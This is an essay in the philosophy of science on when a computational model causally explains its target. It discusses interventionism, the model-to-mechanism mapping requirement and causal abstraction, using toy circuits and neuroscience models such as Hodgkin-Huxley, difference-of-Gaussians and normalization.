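# When a model is too unlike its target to explain it causally

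## Models, mechanisms and what a causal explanation must deliver

A computational model is a set of equations, a program or a circuit whose behaviour stands in for that of another system, which philosophers of science call the target. A model of how English speakers form the past tense, for instance, takes a present-tense verb as input and gives a past-tense verb as output, and its makers hope that its outputs match those of real speakers. Even if they do, the model may have parts with no obvious counterpart in a speaker's head, or parts that depend on one another in ways that nothing in the head does. Scientists still use such models to explain their targets, and philosophers disagree about when this is justified.

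The disagreement has practical consequences in two areas of research. In neuroscience and psychology, the target is a brain or a mind, and the model may be an artificial neural network (a program made of many simple units whose connection strengths change during training) or a short algorithm written by a psychologist. In artificial intelligence research, the target is the trained network itself, which may be the same one that neuroscientists use as a model. Nobody wrote down the steps the network follows, so researchers look for a simpler description of them.

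Researchers have far more access to trained networks than to brains. Neuroscientists record from a small part of a brain at a time and can change its activity only crudely. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that what researchers can record or alter in a trained network is limited only by the computing power their tools require. This access does not guarantee an explanation. One could write out a language model (a network that learns to predict the next word of a text) as a single enormous mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that such a description would be useless for explaining what the network does in a particular case.

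### Mechanisms, causal models and interventions

The function leaves the mechanism obscure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most writers on the subject now accept, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. A pile of sand weighs the sum of its grains however they are arranged, but a watch tells the time only if its gears are put together in the right way. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, attributes many disputes in this field to confusion between mechanisms in the world, representations of mechanisms, and explanations. Here "mechanism" always means something in the target.

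A causal model is one way to represent a mechanism. It has a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a function for each variable that determines its value from the values of others. Suppose a model's three variables are air pressure, the reading on a barometer, and whether a storm comes. Pressure determines both the reading and whether a storm comes. The reading has no influence on the storm, although people can use it to forecast one.

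An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Somebody who turns the barometer's needle by hand intervenes on the reading. In the model, this means replacing the function that computes the reading from the pressure with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. Turning the needle doesn't affect whether a storm comes, so a low reading set by hand is not evidence of a storm, as an observed one would be.

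Only some ways of changing a variable count as interventions on it. The philosopher James Woodward, whose 2003 book is the standard statement of the approach, sets four conditions. The intervention alone must fix the variable, it must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable, it must not result from anything else that affects the outcome by such a route, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. A doctor who hands out a worthless drug can violate the second condition, because patients can get better simply by expecting the pill to work. Patients who take the drug then recover more often even though the doctor decided who took it, so the experiment is misleading.

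These conditions are causal, so the account cannot define causation in terms of something more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* concedes this and argues that the circularity is harmless. To check that an intervention on a variable meets the conditions, an experimenter needs to know some causal facts, but not whether that variable affects the outcome. Otherwise, experiments could not establish new causal facts.

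### Why prediction is not enough

For much of the twentieth century, the leading view of explanation, which Carl Hempel worked out in most detail, was that we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances. The deduction shows that the event was to be expected. On this view, a model that predicts well from general principles nearly provides an explanation.

Woodward's *Explanation* reviews the cases that turned philosophers against the view that explaining something means deducing it from laws. The height of a flagpole can be deduced from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Similarly, it is true that men who take birth-control pills do not get pregnant, so one can deduce that Mr Jones, who takes them, will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Woodward argues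 that a good explanation shows how the outcome depends on the factors it cites. Changing the height of the pole changes the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving the light source leaves the pole as it is. On this interventionist account, explaining something means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different.

Better statistics cannot show which of two causal models is right if both fit any possible data equally well. The Stanford entry on manipulability gives an example with two systems of equations, shown here with coefficients added. The first system is $Y = 2X + U$ and $Z = X + 3Y + V$, where $U$ and $V$ stand for unmeasured outside influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z = 7X + W$, with $W = 3U + V$. Replacing the second equation with this one gives a system with exactly the same solutions, so any data on $X$, $Y$ and $Z$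 fit both systems equally well. But an intervention that raises $Y$ by one unit raises $Z$ by three units in the original system and leaves $Z$ unchanged in the rewritten one.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver calls a model phenomenally adequate when its mapping from inputs to outputs is close enough to the target's for the purpose at hand, and he lists such models that explain nothing. One is Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which gives the positions of the planets in the night sky. Another is a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. Most people don't multiply that way.

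Craver grants that examples cannot settle what ought to count as an explanation. An opponent could insist that Ptolemy did explain the motions of the planets, and that the examples only record how people happen to talk. Craver argues instead that a model describing the underlying mechanism is more useful. It shows why the relations between input and output are as they are, and therefore also when they would change or break down, which gives its users more control over the target. The difference between this model and one that merely summarises behaviour is thus one of degree, and Craver allows that the second can still be used to answer some what-if questions. A very small example will show which ones more clearly than a planetary system would.

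### Two circuits for one task

Suppose a person sees two pairs of objects, first a pair of shapes and then a pair of faces, and must judge whether both pairs exhibit the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The psychologist David Premack introduced a task of this sort in 1983, and researchers have used it since as a test of abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary of the evidence, humans and chimpanzees can do it, though two-year-olds need some symbolic help, and other primates and pigeons have not been shown to do it.

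Code each object as 0 or 1 (diamond or square, smiling or frowning), so that there are four binary inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and 16 possible cases. Write $\mathrm{eq}(x, y)$ for the function that gives 1 when $x$ and $y$ are equal and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that solve the task. Circuit $M$ compares each pair and then compares the two results:

$$B_1 = \mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2), \quad B_2 = \mathrm{eq}(A_3, A_4), \quad C = \mathrm{eq}(B_1, B_2)$$

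Circuit $M^*$ gets the answer from all four inputs in one step, by a function $f$ that one can picture as a table with 16 rows. It also has a unit that registers whether the first pair matches, and that unit feeds nothing:

$$D_1 = \mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2), \quad D_2 = f(A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4), \quad C = D_2$$

Both circuits give the same output $C$ on all 16 inputs. Suppose $M^*$ is the target, $M$ is the model proposed for it, and we intervene on the unit for the first pair. With the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the shapes match but the faces do not, so the correct answer is 0.

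| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | First-pair unit | Other middle unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $M$, first-pair unit forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $M^*$, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $M^*$, first-pair unit forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output flips in $M$ but not in $M^*$, because nothing downstream in $M^*$ depends on $D_1$. The same is true for all 16 inputs: forcing the first-pair unit to the opposite of its normal value always flips the output of $M$ and never flips the output of $M^*$. So a scientist who relied on $M$ would predict the undisturbed behaviour of $M^*$ perfectly but would be wrong every time about what this intervention does to $M^*$.

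Whether an experimenter notices the difference between the two circuits depends on which intervention she chooses. If she always holds the unit at 0, the circuits still give the same output in the eight cases where it was already at 0.

Recording the target's internal activity would not have exposed the error either. $B_1$ and $D_1$ have the same value on every input, so a recording from $D_1$ would match what $M$ predicts. Researchers who study trained networks often meet this problem. A common method, probing, trains a small separate program to read some property from a network's internal activity, and a probe would read "the first pair matches" from $M^*$ without error. Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might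 work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word.

$M$ is not wrong about everything, though. Setting an input is an intervention too, and if the question is what the output would have been had the second face been smiling, $M$ gives the right answer for $M^*$. Anyone who only wants to steer $M^*$ from outside needs nothing better. The errors begin with questions about the middle of the circuit, such as what would follow from damage to one unit, or whether the system could put an intermediate result to some other use. An agent built like $M$ has a unit that carries the answer to "do the two faces match?", and $M^*$ has no such unit. (One can still work the answer out from $D_1$ and $D_2$ together, but nothing in the circuit does so.)

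### Material, grain and organisation

One difference between $M$ and $M^*$ is easy to confuse with others that may be less serious.

A difference in material alone does not disqualify a model, such as a silicon model of a brain area, from causally explaining its target. Engineers could build $M$ from relays, transistors or water valves, and the three equations would be true of each device, so every what-if question about $M$'s variables would have the same answer in all of them. The material matters when the question is about the material itself, such as what a drug does to nerve cells, but then the problem is that the model lacks the relevant variable.

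A model differs from its target in grain when it leaves out some detail but keeps the dependencies among what remains. Suppose that, in place of $B_1$, a target has two detectors, one that switches on when both shapes are diamonds and one that switches on when both are squares, and that its output unit treats either signal as a match. $M$ omits these detectors, but setting $B_1$ to 0 in $M$ has the same effect on the output as switching off both detectors in the target.

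Leaving out detail can even improve an explanation. Woodward considers a gas that expands into a larger container. No one could realistically compile a complete record of the paths of its roughly $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, and such a record would omit the fact that almost any other arrangement of molecules with the same initial pressure, temperature and volume would have led to the same final pressure. A coarser description in terms of those three quantities includes this what-if information.

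It is harder to say how much a model may leave out. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Craver regards their model as a sketch that became an explanation only as later researchers discovered the underlying mechanism. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* argues instead that the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell by deliberately leaving out molecular details. The interventionist account may be unable to decide such cases on its own. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's version constrains the choice of variables too little, so it either fails to favour high-level explanations or favours them too much.

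$M$ and $M^*$ differ in organisation, because the model's parts depend on one another in ways the target's parts do not. The output depends on the first-pair unit in $M$ but not in $M^*$. Both circuits have seven variables, so neither is a coarser description of the other, and both could be built from the same components.

This difference at first seems to be the one that threatens causal explanation, because what-if questions are about what depends on what. It naturally motivates the correspondence requirement (3M), under which an explanatory model's variables and dependencies must match the parts and causal relations of the mechanism. The theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to make the difference precise by comparing how a detailed causal model and a simpler one respond to matched interventions.

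The case against $M$ is less settled than the table suggests. Geiger and colleagues show that for every intervention on $M$, some operation on $M^*$ reproduces it, provided that the operation may be complicated enough. For example, we can get the effect of forcing $B_1$ to 0 by holding $D_1$ at 0 while replacing the function of $D_2$ with one that gives 1 exactly when the two faces differ. With the input 1, 1, 0, 1, $M^*$ then outputs 1, as $M$ did. This operation rewires one unit as well as setting another, so it is no longer an intervention in the plain sense, and many people will feel that it changes the target into a different circuit. Anyone who defends $M$ as an account of $M^*$ has to say why rewiring $D_2$ should count as a way of setting the first comparison, while critics have to say which operations count and why.

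## The requirement that a model's parts match the mechanism's parts

Critics who reject $M$ as an account of $M^*$ need a general reason for doing so, and the correspondence requirement supplies one. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, call it model-to-mechanism mapping, hence 3M. On their account, two things hold of a successful explanatory model in neuroscience:

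- (a) Its variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon.
- (b) The dependencies it posits among those variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

$M$ fails on both counts as an account of $M^*$. It has a variable, $B_2$, for whether the faces match, but no unit in $M^*$ encodes this. Its output also depends on the first-pair unit, unlike the output of $M^*$. $D_1$ has the same value as $B_1$ on every input, but it is not really a counterpart, because a mechanism includes only parts that help to produce the phenomenon and $D_1$ contributes nothing to the output.

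### Threshold or degree

The requirement has two versions, both from 2011. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that a model explains a phenomenon "to the extent that" the requirement's clauses are true of the model. The version he wrote with Craver lacks this phrase. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, points out that readers can reasonably take the joint version to require that everything in the model have a counterpart in the mechanism, which would rule out dummy variables and parameters that nobody can interpret.

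The Hodgkin-Huxley equations include a formula for the flow of potassium, in which Hodgkin and Huxley raised one quantity to the fourth power because the curve then fitted their recordings. They suggested a physical picture that would produce a fourth power, but had no direct evidence for it. If everything in a model must have a counterpart in the mechanism, an exponent that corresponded to nothing would disqualify the whole model. On Kaplan's wording, it would only lower the model's explanatory force, and the rest of the equations could still explain something.

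Kaplan's version of the requirement is very lenient, and perhaps too lenient. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes his statement that "at least one" variable must correspond to a component, and that the model must capture at least one causal dependency among components. The four inputs and the output of $M$ all have counterparts in $M^*$, and the output depends on the inputs in both circuits. If inputs and outputs count as components, $M$ meets this minimum, and so does almost any model that predicts well. The minimum has to concern parts inside the system if it is to exclude anything.

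The two versions are probably closer than this suggests. The joint paper also makes a graded claim, quoted by Ross, that models have explanatory force "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal some of a mechanism's causal structure, "however dimly". Its abstract adds that a model explains "only if there is a plausible mapping" between the model's elements and the mechanism's. A natural way to combine these statements is to say that a model with no plausible counterparts in the target explains nothing, and that past this threshold a model explains more as more of it corresponds to the mechanism. On this reading, a model with one uninterpretable parameter is flawed but can still explain its target.

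If explanatory force comes in degrees, saying only that a model "explains" its target is not very informative. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, a set of guidelines for the debate about artificial neural networks, recommends that researchers also specify which aspects of the model explain the target and how much explanatory information the model contains.

The graded reading also softens a consequence of 3M that many people dislike. *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* (Brun, Konsman and Polger, 2024) says 3M implies that a model with idealized parts, which correspond to nothing in the target, is always inferior to any model whose parts all correspond. This follows only if one unmatched part outweighs any number of matched ones. A model with twenty matched variables and one idealized variable could still explain more than a model with only two variables,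 both matched.

### The argument for the requirement

The case for 3M is an argument from what explanations are for. It has three premises:

1. Some models describe or predict a phenomenon without explaining it, and a theory of explanation must separate them from models that explain.
2. A model that explains identifies causes of the phenomenon, so its users know what would change if they intervened on those causes, and can use this knowledge for control.
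3. A model can do this only if its variables stand for parts of the mechanism and its dependencies stand for causal relations among those parts.

The conclusion is that a model explains only if it satisfies 3M.

Most philosophers accept the first premise because of examples like Ptolemy's. Craver adds the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that simulates people's ability to play noughts and crosses. Nobody thinks that a blueprint of its gears explains how people play. The main dissenters are philosophers who study dynamical models, which are equations for how a system's state changes over time. Ross cites Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein, who hold that such a model is a sufficient explanation if it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Ross rejects 3M herself, but she thinks that defences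 of this kind rest on predictive success and never identify another sense in which the models explain. This is slightly harsh, since Woodward's account requires exactly these predictions about other circumstances. But a model can be right about some changes in circumstances and wrong about others, as $M$ was.

The second premise comes from Woodward, whose notion of a cause Kaplan and Craver rely on. Brun and colleagues add the practical point that experimenters and doctors can't intervene on things that don't exist. If a part of a model has no counterpart in the brain, no drug or electrode can act on it.

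The third premise is the weak one, because it is true only of questions about the inside of the system. $M$ is good enough for controlling $M^*$ through its inputs, although $B_2$ has no adequate counterpart there. Chirimuuta uses this point to argue that the Gabor model, a formula for the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, answers what-if questions without satisfying 3M.

A narrower conclusion still holds, that a model explains how a system's inner workings produce its behaviour only if the model's parts correspond to the system's parts. Kaplan and Craver make the stronger claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. But Craver's 2007 book leaves room for other kinds of explanation, as Chirimuuta notes, and Craver could accept the narrower conclusion without giving up much.

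### Receptive fields and moving fingers

Kaplan and Craver apply the requirement to two models that predict well. One concerns retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Each has a receptive field, the patch of the visual scene where light affects its firing. In many of these cells, light in the middle of the patch raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. The difference-of-Gaussians model, which dates from the 1960s, captures this pattern by subtracting a low, broad bell curve from a tall, narrow one:

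$$S(r) = k_c\, e^{-(r/r_c)^2} - k_s\, e^{-(r/r_s)^2}$$

Here $S(r)$ is the effect of a point of light at distance $r$ from the centre, $k_c$ and $k_s$ are the heights of the two curves, and $r_c$ and $r_s$ are their widths. The predicted response to a pattern of light is the sum of the effects of all its points. With $k_c = 10$, $r_c = 1$, $k_s = 1$ and $r_s = 3$, uniform light over the whole field gives a response of $10\pi - 9\pi = \pi$, because the surround cancels most of the centre's effect. A spot of radius 1 gives about $5.4\pi$, so the model predicts that a small spot drives the cell more than five times as strongly as uniform light.

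Physiologists can measure the light and the firing rate, but the subtracted curve doesn't correspond to any one kind of cell or connection. Several kinds of cell contribute to the surround, including horizontal cells, which act on the eye's light receptors, and amacrine cells, which act closer to the output. The numbers $k_s$ and $r_s$ summarise their joint effect, so two retinas in which these cells contributed in different proportions could have the same curve. The equation can't predict what a drug that silences horizontal cells would do to the receptive field, because it doesn't show whether $k_s$, $r_s$ or both would change. The narrow curve has the same problem, because it summarises the joint effect of many receptors and the cells that pool their signals.

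Kaplan doesn't regard the model as useless. Chirimuuta reports that Kaplan uses it as one of three cases to try to show that neuroscientists make their models more explanatory step by step, by adding biophysical detail as they discover it.

The other test case is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger coordination, published in 1985. Suppose someone wags both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. At a slow pace, people can sustain a mirror-image pattern, in which both fingers move inwards together, or a parallel pattern, in which both move left and then both move right. As the metronome speeds up, the parallel pattern breaks down and the fingers switch to the mirror-image one. The reverse switch doesn't happen. The model describes this with a single variable, the relative phase $\phi$, which is 0 for the mirror-image pattern and $\pi$ for the parallel one:

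$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a \sin\phi - 2b \sin 2\phi$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are positive, and the ratio $b/a$ falls as the pace rises. A small disturbance $\varepsilon$ from the mirror-image pattern changes at the rate $-(a + 4b)\varepsilon$, so it always dies away. Near the parallel pattern the rate is $(a - 4b)\varepsilon$, so a disturbance dies away only while $b/a$ is greater than $1/4$. When the pace pushes the ratio below this value, the slightest disturbance grows until the fingers reach the mirror-image pattern. The system has then lost one of its two attractors, the states it settles into from nearby starting points. As *Philosophy of Neuroscience* explains, researchers who have identified a system's attractors can determine how it will evolve from its current state.

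The coefficients $a$ and $b$ determine how strongly each pattern attracts the movement, but neither represents the strength of an identified connection in the nervous system. The model therefore predicts the effect of a faster metronome but not the effect of damage to one brain area.

It is less clear whether $\phi$ meets clause (a). The clause allows variables to correspond to organisational features, and the relative phase is a relation between two real parts of the body, so a defender of the model can argue that it does. Kaplan and Craver reply to arguments for dynamical models in general that such variables are not "the underlying parts of the mechanism" (quoted in Ross). For the finger model their reply seems stronger than the defence, because the relative phase is what the model is supposed to explain, and the question is what in the nervous system makes it behave as it does.

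This verdict doesn't apply to every dynamical model. Zednik (2011) observes that philosophers usually rely on the finger model when they present dynamical explanation as a search for laws, and he contrasts it with two other models. One explains why infants keep reaching for an object in the wrong place, and the other explains how a simple simulated agent sorts what it perceives into categories. Both use the same mathematical tools as the finger model, but they resemble mechanistic explanations. A differential equation can satisfy 3M if its terms stand for features of the mechanism.

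### Whether more detail explains better

If a model explains more when more of it corresponds to the mechanism, the best explanation might seem to be one that includes everything. Kaplan came close to accepting this. Ross quotes him as writing that a modeller who includes more mechanistically relevant details, for instance by adding variables for further components or adjusting the parameters to fit the mechanism more closely, "correspondingly improves the quality of the explanation". Chirimuuta calls this the assumption that more details are better, and infers that the ideal would be a complete description of the mechanism, which every actual model only approximates.

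Kaplan allows modellers to leave out details only if nobody knows them or if including them would make the computation too difficult. So a modeller with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power would have no reason to omit anything. Chirimuuta gives the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer, as an example of research in this spirit.

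Woodward's example of the expanding gas already counts against that ideal, because a coarser description explains the gas's behavior better. Craver denies holding the view in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports his reply that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate pragmatic reasons to leave details out. But this doesn't answer Chirimuuta, who complains that mechanists treat leaving out details only as a convenience, when it can improve an explanation.

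Craver and Kaplan gave a more substantial answer in 2020. They argued that we explain contrasts, such as why a neuron fired rather than staying silent, and that adding detail improves an explanation if, and only if, the detail is relevant to the contrast. Suppose the neuron's inputs pushed the voltage across its membrane past the point at which sodium channels open in large numbers. It would still have fired if the concentration of sodium outside the cell had been slightly different, so adding the exact concentration doesn't improve the explanation. If we ask instead why the pulse peaked at 40 millivolts rather than 35, a good explanation includes the concentration because it affects the peak. Miłkowski, a mechanist, reaches a similar position in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2016), arguing that explanatory models should contain only causally relevant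 detail, even when they simulate a large part of a brain.

This answer deals with the crude charge, but a model can also add detail at lower levels. Each sodium channel is a protein, and altering a few of its atoms can stop it from opening. Those atoms therefore make a difference to whether the cell fires, so it seems that the explanation should include them, and perhaps their parts too. A mechanist can reply that the atoms matter only through what the channel does, so a model that already includes the channel's behaviour gains nothing from them. That is plausible if the question is why the cell fired on this occasion. But a model that included the atoms could also predict how a mutation in the channel would affect firing, and it isn't obvious that this belongs to a different question. We can use contrasts to settle which details count only after we have decided how much the contrast covers.

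Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini defended abstraction more directly in 2016. They are also mechanists, and Brun and colleagues group them with Kaplan and Craver among those who make a computational model's explanatory value depend on the underlying mechanism. But Boone and Piccinini think even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out, because many phenomena are general. Ganglion cells in cats and monkeys, for example, respond to a centre and a surround although the animals' retinas differ in many ways. An explanation of what these cells have in common must identify the components and causal powers that the retinas share, and it omits their differences. An abstract variable can then correspond to a real, complex component described without the details that vary.

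This defence works for differences in grain. It vindicates $M$ as an account of the circuit with two detectors in place of $B_1$, since that circuit contains all the dependencies in $M$. It doesn't help with $M^*$, whose dependencies differ from the target's. Nor does it help with idealization, because a model that sets friction to zero is false, while one that omits friction can be true in what it does state.

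### What counts as a part, and as corresponding

All these arguments rest on the assumption that we can tell what a mechanism's parts are. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not justified this assumption. As she reconstructs their theory, an explanation must represent causal relations, divide the system into the proper parts and describe it at the right level. She finds that the standards they have offered for these conditions still allow an enormous range of models, including bad ones.

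The two circuits show that whether a model's parts match its target's can depend on what we count as a part. In $M^*$, $\mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2)$ is 1 exactly when the two faces match. If we count this combination as a part, $B_2$ has a counterpart after all. Comparing it with $D_1$ gives $D_2$, and therefore the output, just as comparing $B_2$ with $B_1$ gives the output in $M$. Even the strange operation that rewired $D_2$ while holding $D_1$ at 0 now looks reasonable, because it sets the first comparison to 0 and leaves the second as it was. Under this description of $M^*$, $M$ seems to satisfy both clauses.

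Critics of $M$ who deny that $\mathrm{eq}(D_1, D_2)$ is a part need a rule that accepts some combinations of units and rejects others, and 3M doesn't contain one. Their obvious argument is that no unit in the circuit computes it, and Kaplan's version of clause (a) does ask for "identifiable" components. But neuroscientists often find that a quantity such as the direction of a movement shows up in the joint activity of many cells and in no single one, and a rule that excluded every combination of units would exclude these findings too.

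It is also unclear how closely a variable must match its counterpart. In the early 1960s Richard FitzHugh reduced the number of variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley model so that, as Ross explains, researchers could see the whole system's behaviour on a graph. Models of this type can have two variables, one for everything that drives the neuron's voltage up and one for everything that brings it back down. These models can pass 3M if a variable may correspond to several components, but they fail if each variable needs a separate component, even though simplifying the Hodgkin-Huxley equations yields them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a request for a mechanism as a request for "at least some of the details" between cause and effect, which does not settle the question.

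Some later writers have tried to repair the requirement. One revision for neural networks, known as 3M++, specifies more fully how loose the correspondence may be. Ross thinks this repair is not enough, because an even more abstract model of the neuron explains what neurons do without representing the causal details of any particular cell.

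## Explanations claimed for models whose parts do not match

The more abstract model Ross has in mind describes a neuron with a single variable. It is part of an explanation of a pattern that Alan Hodgkin found in 1948, when he injected currents of different strengths into single nerve cells from crabs. Class I cells fire very slowly when the current is barely strong enough to make them fire, and speed up smoothly as it increases. Class II cells need a stronger current, start at a higher rate and speed up only a little. Neuroscientists have since found class I firing in many animals, and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. This is puzzling because these cells differ greatly inside. There are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel.

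### One equation for many neurons

Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the main part of an answer in 1986. Researchers can simplify a detailed model of a neuron by grouping its variables according to their speed and their effect on the voltage, and then replacing the fastest ones with the values they quickly approach. When they do this for class I neurons, the change from rest to firing always has the same geometry. The neuron's possible states include a loop, and a resting state on this loop disappears once the current is strong enough. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a continuous change of variables turns any model with this kind of transition into one canonical equation:

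$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\, r$$

Here $\theta$ is the neuron's position on a circle, one full turn is one pulse, and $r$ represents the input current. If $r$ is negative, the neuron rests at a position where $\theta' = 0$. If $r$ is positive, $\theta$ keeps increasing, so the neuron fires repeatedly. But its speed at $\theta = 0$ is only $2r$, so when $r$ is just above zero the neuron stays near that point for a long time between pulses. Solving the equation gives a firing rate of $\sqrt{r}/\pi$, which rises smoothly from zero, as in Hodgkin's class I cells.

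Ross argues that this model violates the correspondence requirement. The input $r$ comes from outside the neuron, and $\theta$ describes what the whole cell is doing, so neither stands for a part of the mechanism. She also thinks the model answers a kind of question that mechanists neglect. Following the philosopher Robert Batterman, she distinguishes asking why something happens in one system from asking why it happens in many systems that differ from one another. A description of a rat neuron's channels answers the first question but not the second, because a crab neuron has different channels.

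Mechanists have a good answer to Ross, who concedes that the canonical equation on its own might merely describe class I firing. She says the explanation also includes the mathematical steps deriving it from the detailed models. But these steps help explain neurons only if the detailed models are roughly right about neurons. Deriving the same equation from models of imaginary cells would explain nothing about crabs. Correspondence therefore still matters for the detailed models, even if the final equation fails 3M as Kaplan and Craver worded it.

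The canonical model differs from its targets mainly in being less detailed. The derivation discards the differences between channels and keeps the way a cell's activity depends on its input. It also idealizes by treating a fast variable as if it reached its final value instantly. This is harmless because researchers know the assumption is false and can check that the error shrinks as the difference in speed between the fast and slow variables grows.

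### Belonging to the same class

Ross's argument draws on a more general one. In 2014 Batterman and Collin Rice argued that some explanatory models do not get their explanatory power from features they share with their targets. One of their examples concerns fluids, which flow in similar ways although their molecules differ. A simple computer model produces the same patterns of flow with identical particles that hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to fixed rules. Real molecules do not move this way. Batterman and Rice hold that the model explains the flow of real fluids because both belong to the same universality class, a set of systems that have the same large-scale behaviour despite different small-scale details.

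Physicists can identify such a class mathematically. As Ross describes it, they consider a space of possible systems and repeatedly apply a procedure that removes detail from each system while preserving the form of its behaviour. Systems that end up at the same point belong to the same class. The procedure thus shows which details make no difference, and Batterman and Rice think this gives a minimal model its explanatory power.

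Marc Lange objected in 2015 that Batterman and Rice's account lets explanation run in both directions. If the grid model explains how water flows because both belong to one class, then water should explain the grid model's behaviour equally well. By the same reasoning, the flow of olive oil would explain the flow of water. Lange also argued that the account risks becoming a version of the common-features account it opposes, because membership of a class looks like another feature the model and the target share.

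The first objection seems decisive against the idea that membership alone explains. Batterman and Rice can reply that the model explains only together with the demonstration that the other details are irrelevant. But that demonstration applies equally to water, oil and the grid, so it gives the grid model no special role. The facts the demonstration relies on seem to explain the flow, such as the facts that particles interact only with their neighbours and that collisions conserve momentum. These facts hold both in real fluids and on the grid. The model is wrong about the paths of individual particles but right about what the flow depends on, so we can use it to predict what would happen if we widened a pipe, but not if we deflected one molecule.

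A connectionist model is an artificial neural network that stands in for part of the mind, and its units are very unlike real neurons. Catherine Stinson (2018) argues that such a model can explain a mental ability if the model and the brain are both instances of one generic mechanism, a type of organisation that can occur in different materials and with different details. Researchers experiment on the network to find out what follows from this organisation, then apply what they learn to the brain. On this view, the shared organisation explains the behaviour of both systems, which avoids the problem of direction because neither system has to explain the other.

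Suppose a network stores each memory across many connections, and each connection contributes to many memories. Cutting a few connections will then blur many memories slightly instead of erasing one completely. If the brain stores memories the same way, this would explain why minor damage often has minor effects.

On Stinson's account, a network can explain a brain's behaviour only if the two share a mechanism. Similar behaviour isn't enough to show that they do, since $M$ and $M^*$ always behave alike until someone intervenes on their internal parts. The mechanism may also be described so generically that it explains nothing. For example, brains contain many connected units, but very little follows from that. Stinson's account therefore allows enormous differences in detail, but not in the organisation that produces the effect.

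### One computation in different circuits

Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond best to stripes of a particular orientation. Stripes at right angles to these have little effect by themselves, but they weaken the cell's response when an experimenter lays them over the preferred stripes. A cell that only added up its inputs wouldn't behave like this. David Heeger's normalization model (1992) accounts for the effect by dividing each cell's drive by the pooled drive of a group of cells. A simple version, with numbers chosen for illustration, is

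$$R = \frac{100\, D^2}{10^2 + D^2 + P^2}$$

where $R$ is the cell's response, $D$ is the drive it receives from the preferred stripes, and $P$ is the drive to neighbours that prefer other orientations. If $D = 20$ and $P = 0$, the response is 80. Adding the second set of stripes, so that $P = 20$, lowers it to about 44. The model also predicts that responses level off at high contrast. With no second pattern, doubling $D$ to 40 raises the response only from 80 to 94.

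Chirimuuta uses the normalization model as her main example of a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that the brain applies in many places. Heeger and Matteo Carandini wrote in 2012 that a single mechanism probably doesn't underlie normalization in all systems and species. The same equation fits the responses of neurons that process smell in the fruit fly, for example. Chirimuuta concludes that the usefulness of the computation explains what these cases have in common, and that examining the circuits adds little to this explanation. In one simulation of the fly's smell system, which represented each of 24 types of neuron by a single number, normalization made the neurons' responses less correlated, which reduces the repeated information they carry.

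*Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* takes the mechanist side and denies that a computation needs a distinctive kind of explanation just because a variety of circuits can perform it. That inference does seem too quick, because if two animals' circuits perform the same computation in different ways, we may simply need two mechanistic explanations. We could still ask why both animals evolved the computation, and the answer might well be that it is useful, but this is a different question from how either brain performs it.

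The circuit determines whether the normalization equation is also a causal model of the visual cortex. In 1994 Carandini and Heeger proposed that active neighbours inhibit a cell by making its membrane leakier. In 2002, with Walter Senn, they proposed instead that the suppression arises at the synapses that carry signals into the cortex, which weaken when both patterns drive them. Under the first proposal, silencing the neighbours without affecting these synapses would stop the second set of stripes from weakening the response, as the equation suggests if we read $P$ as the neighbours' activity. Under the second, the suppression would remain.

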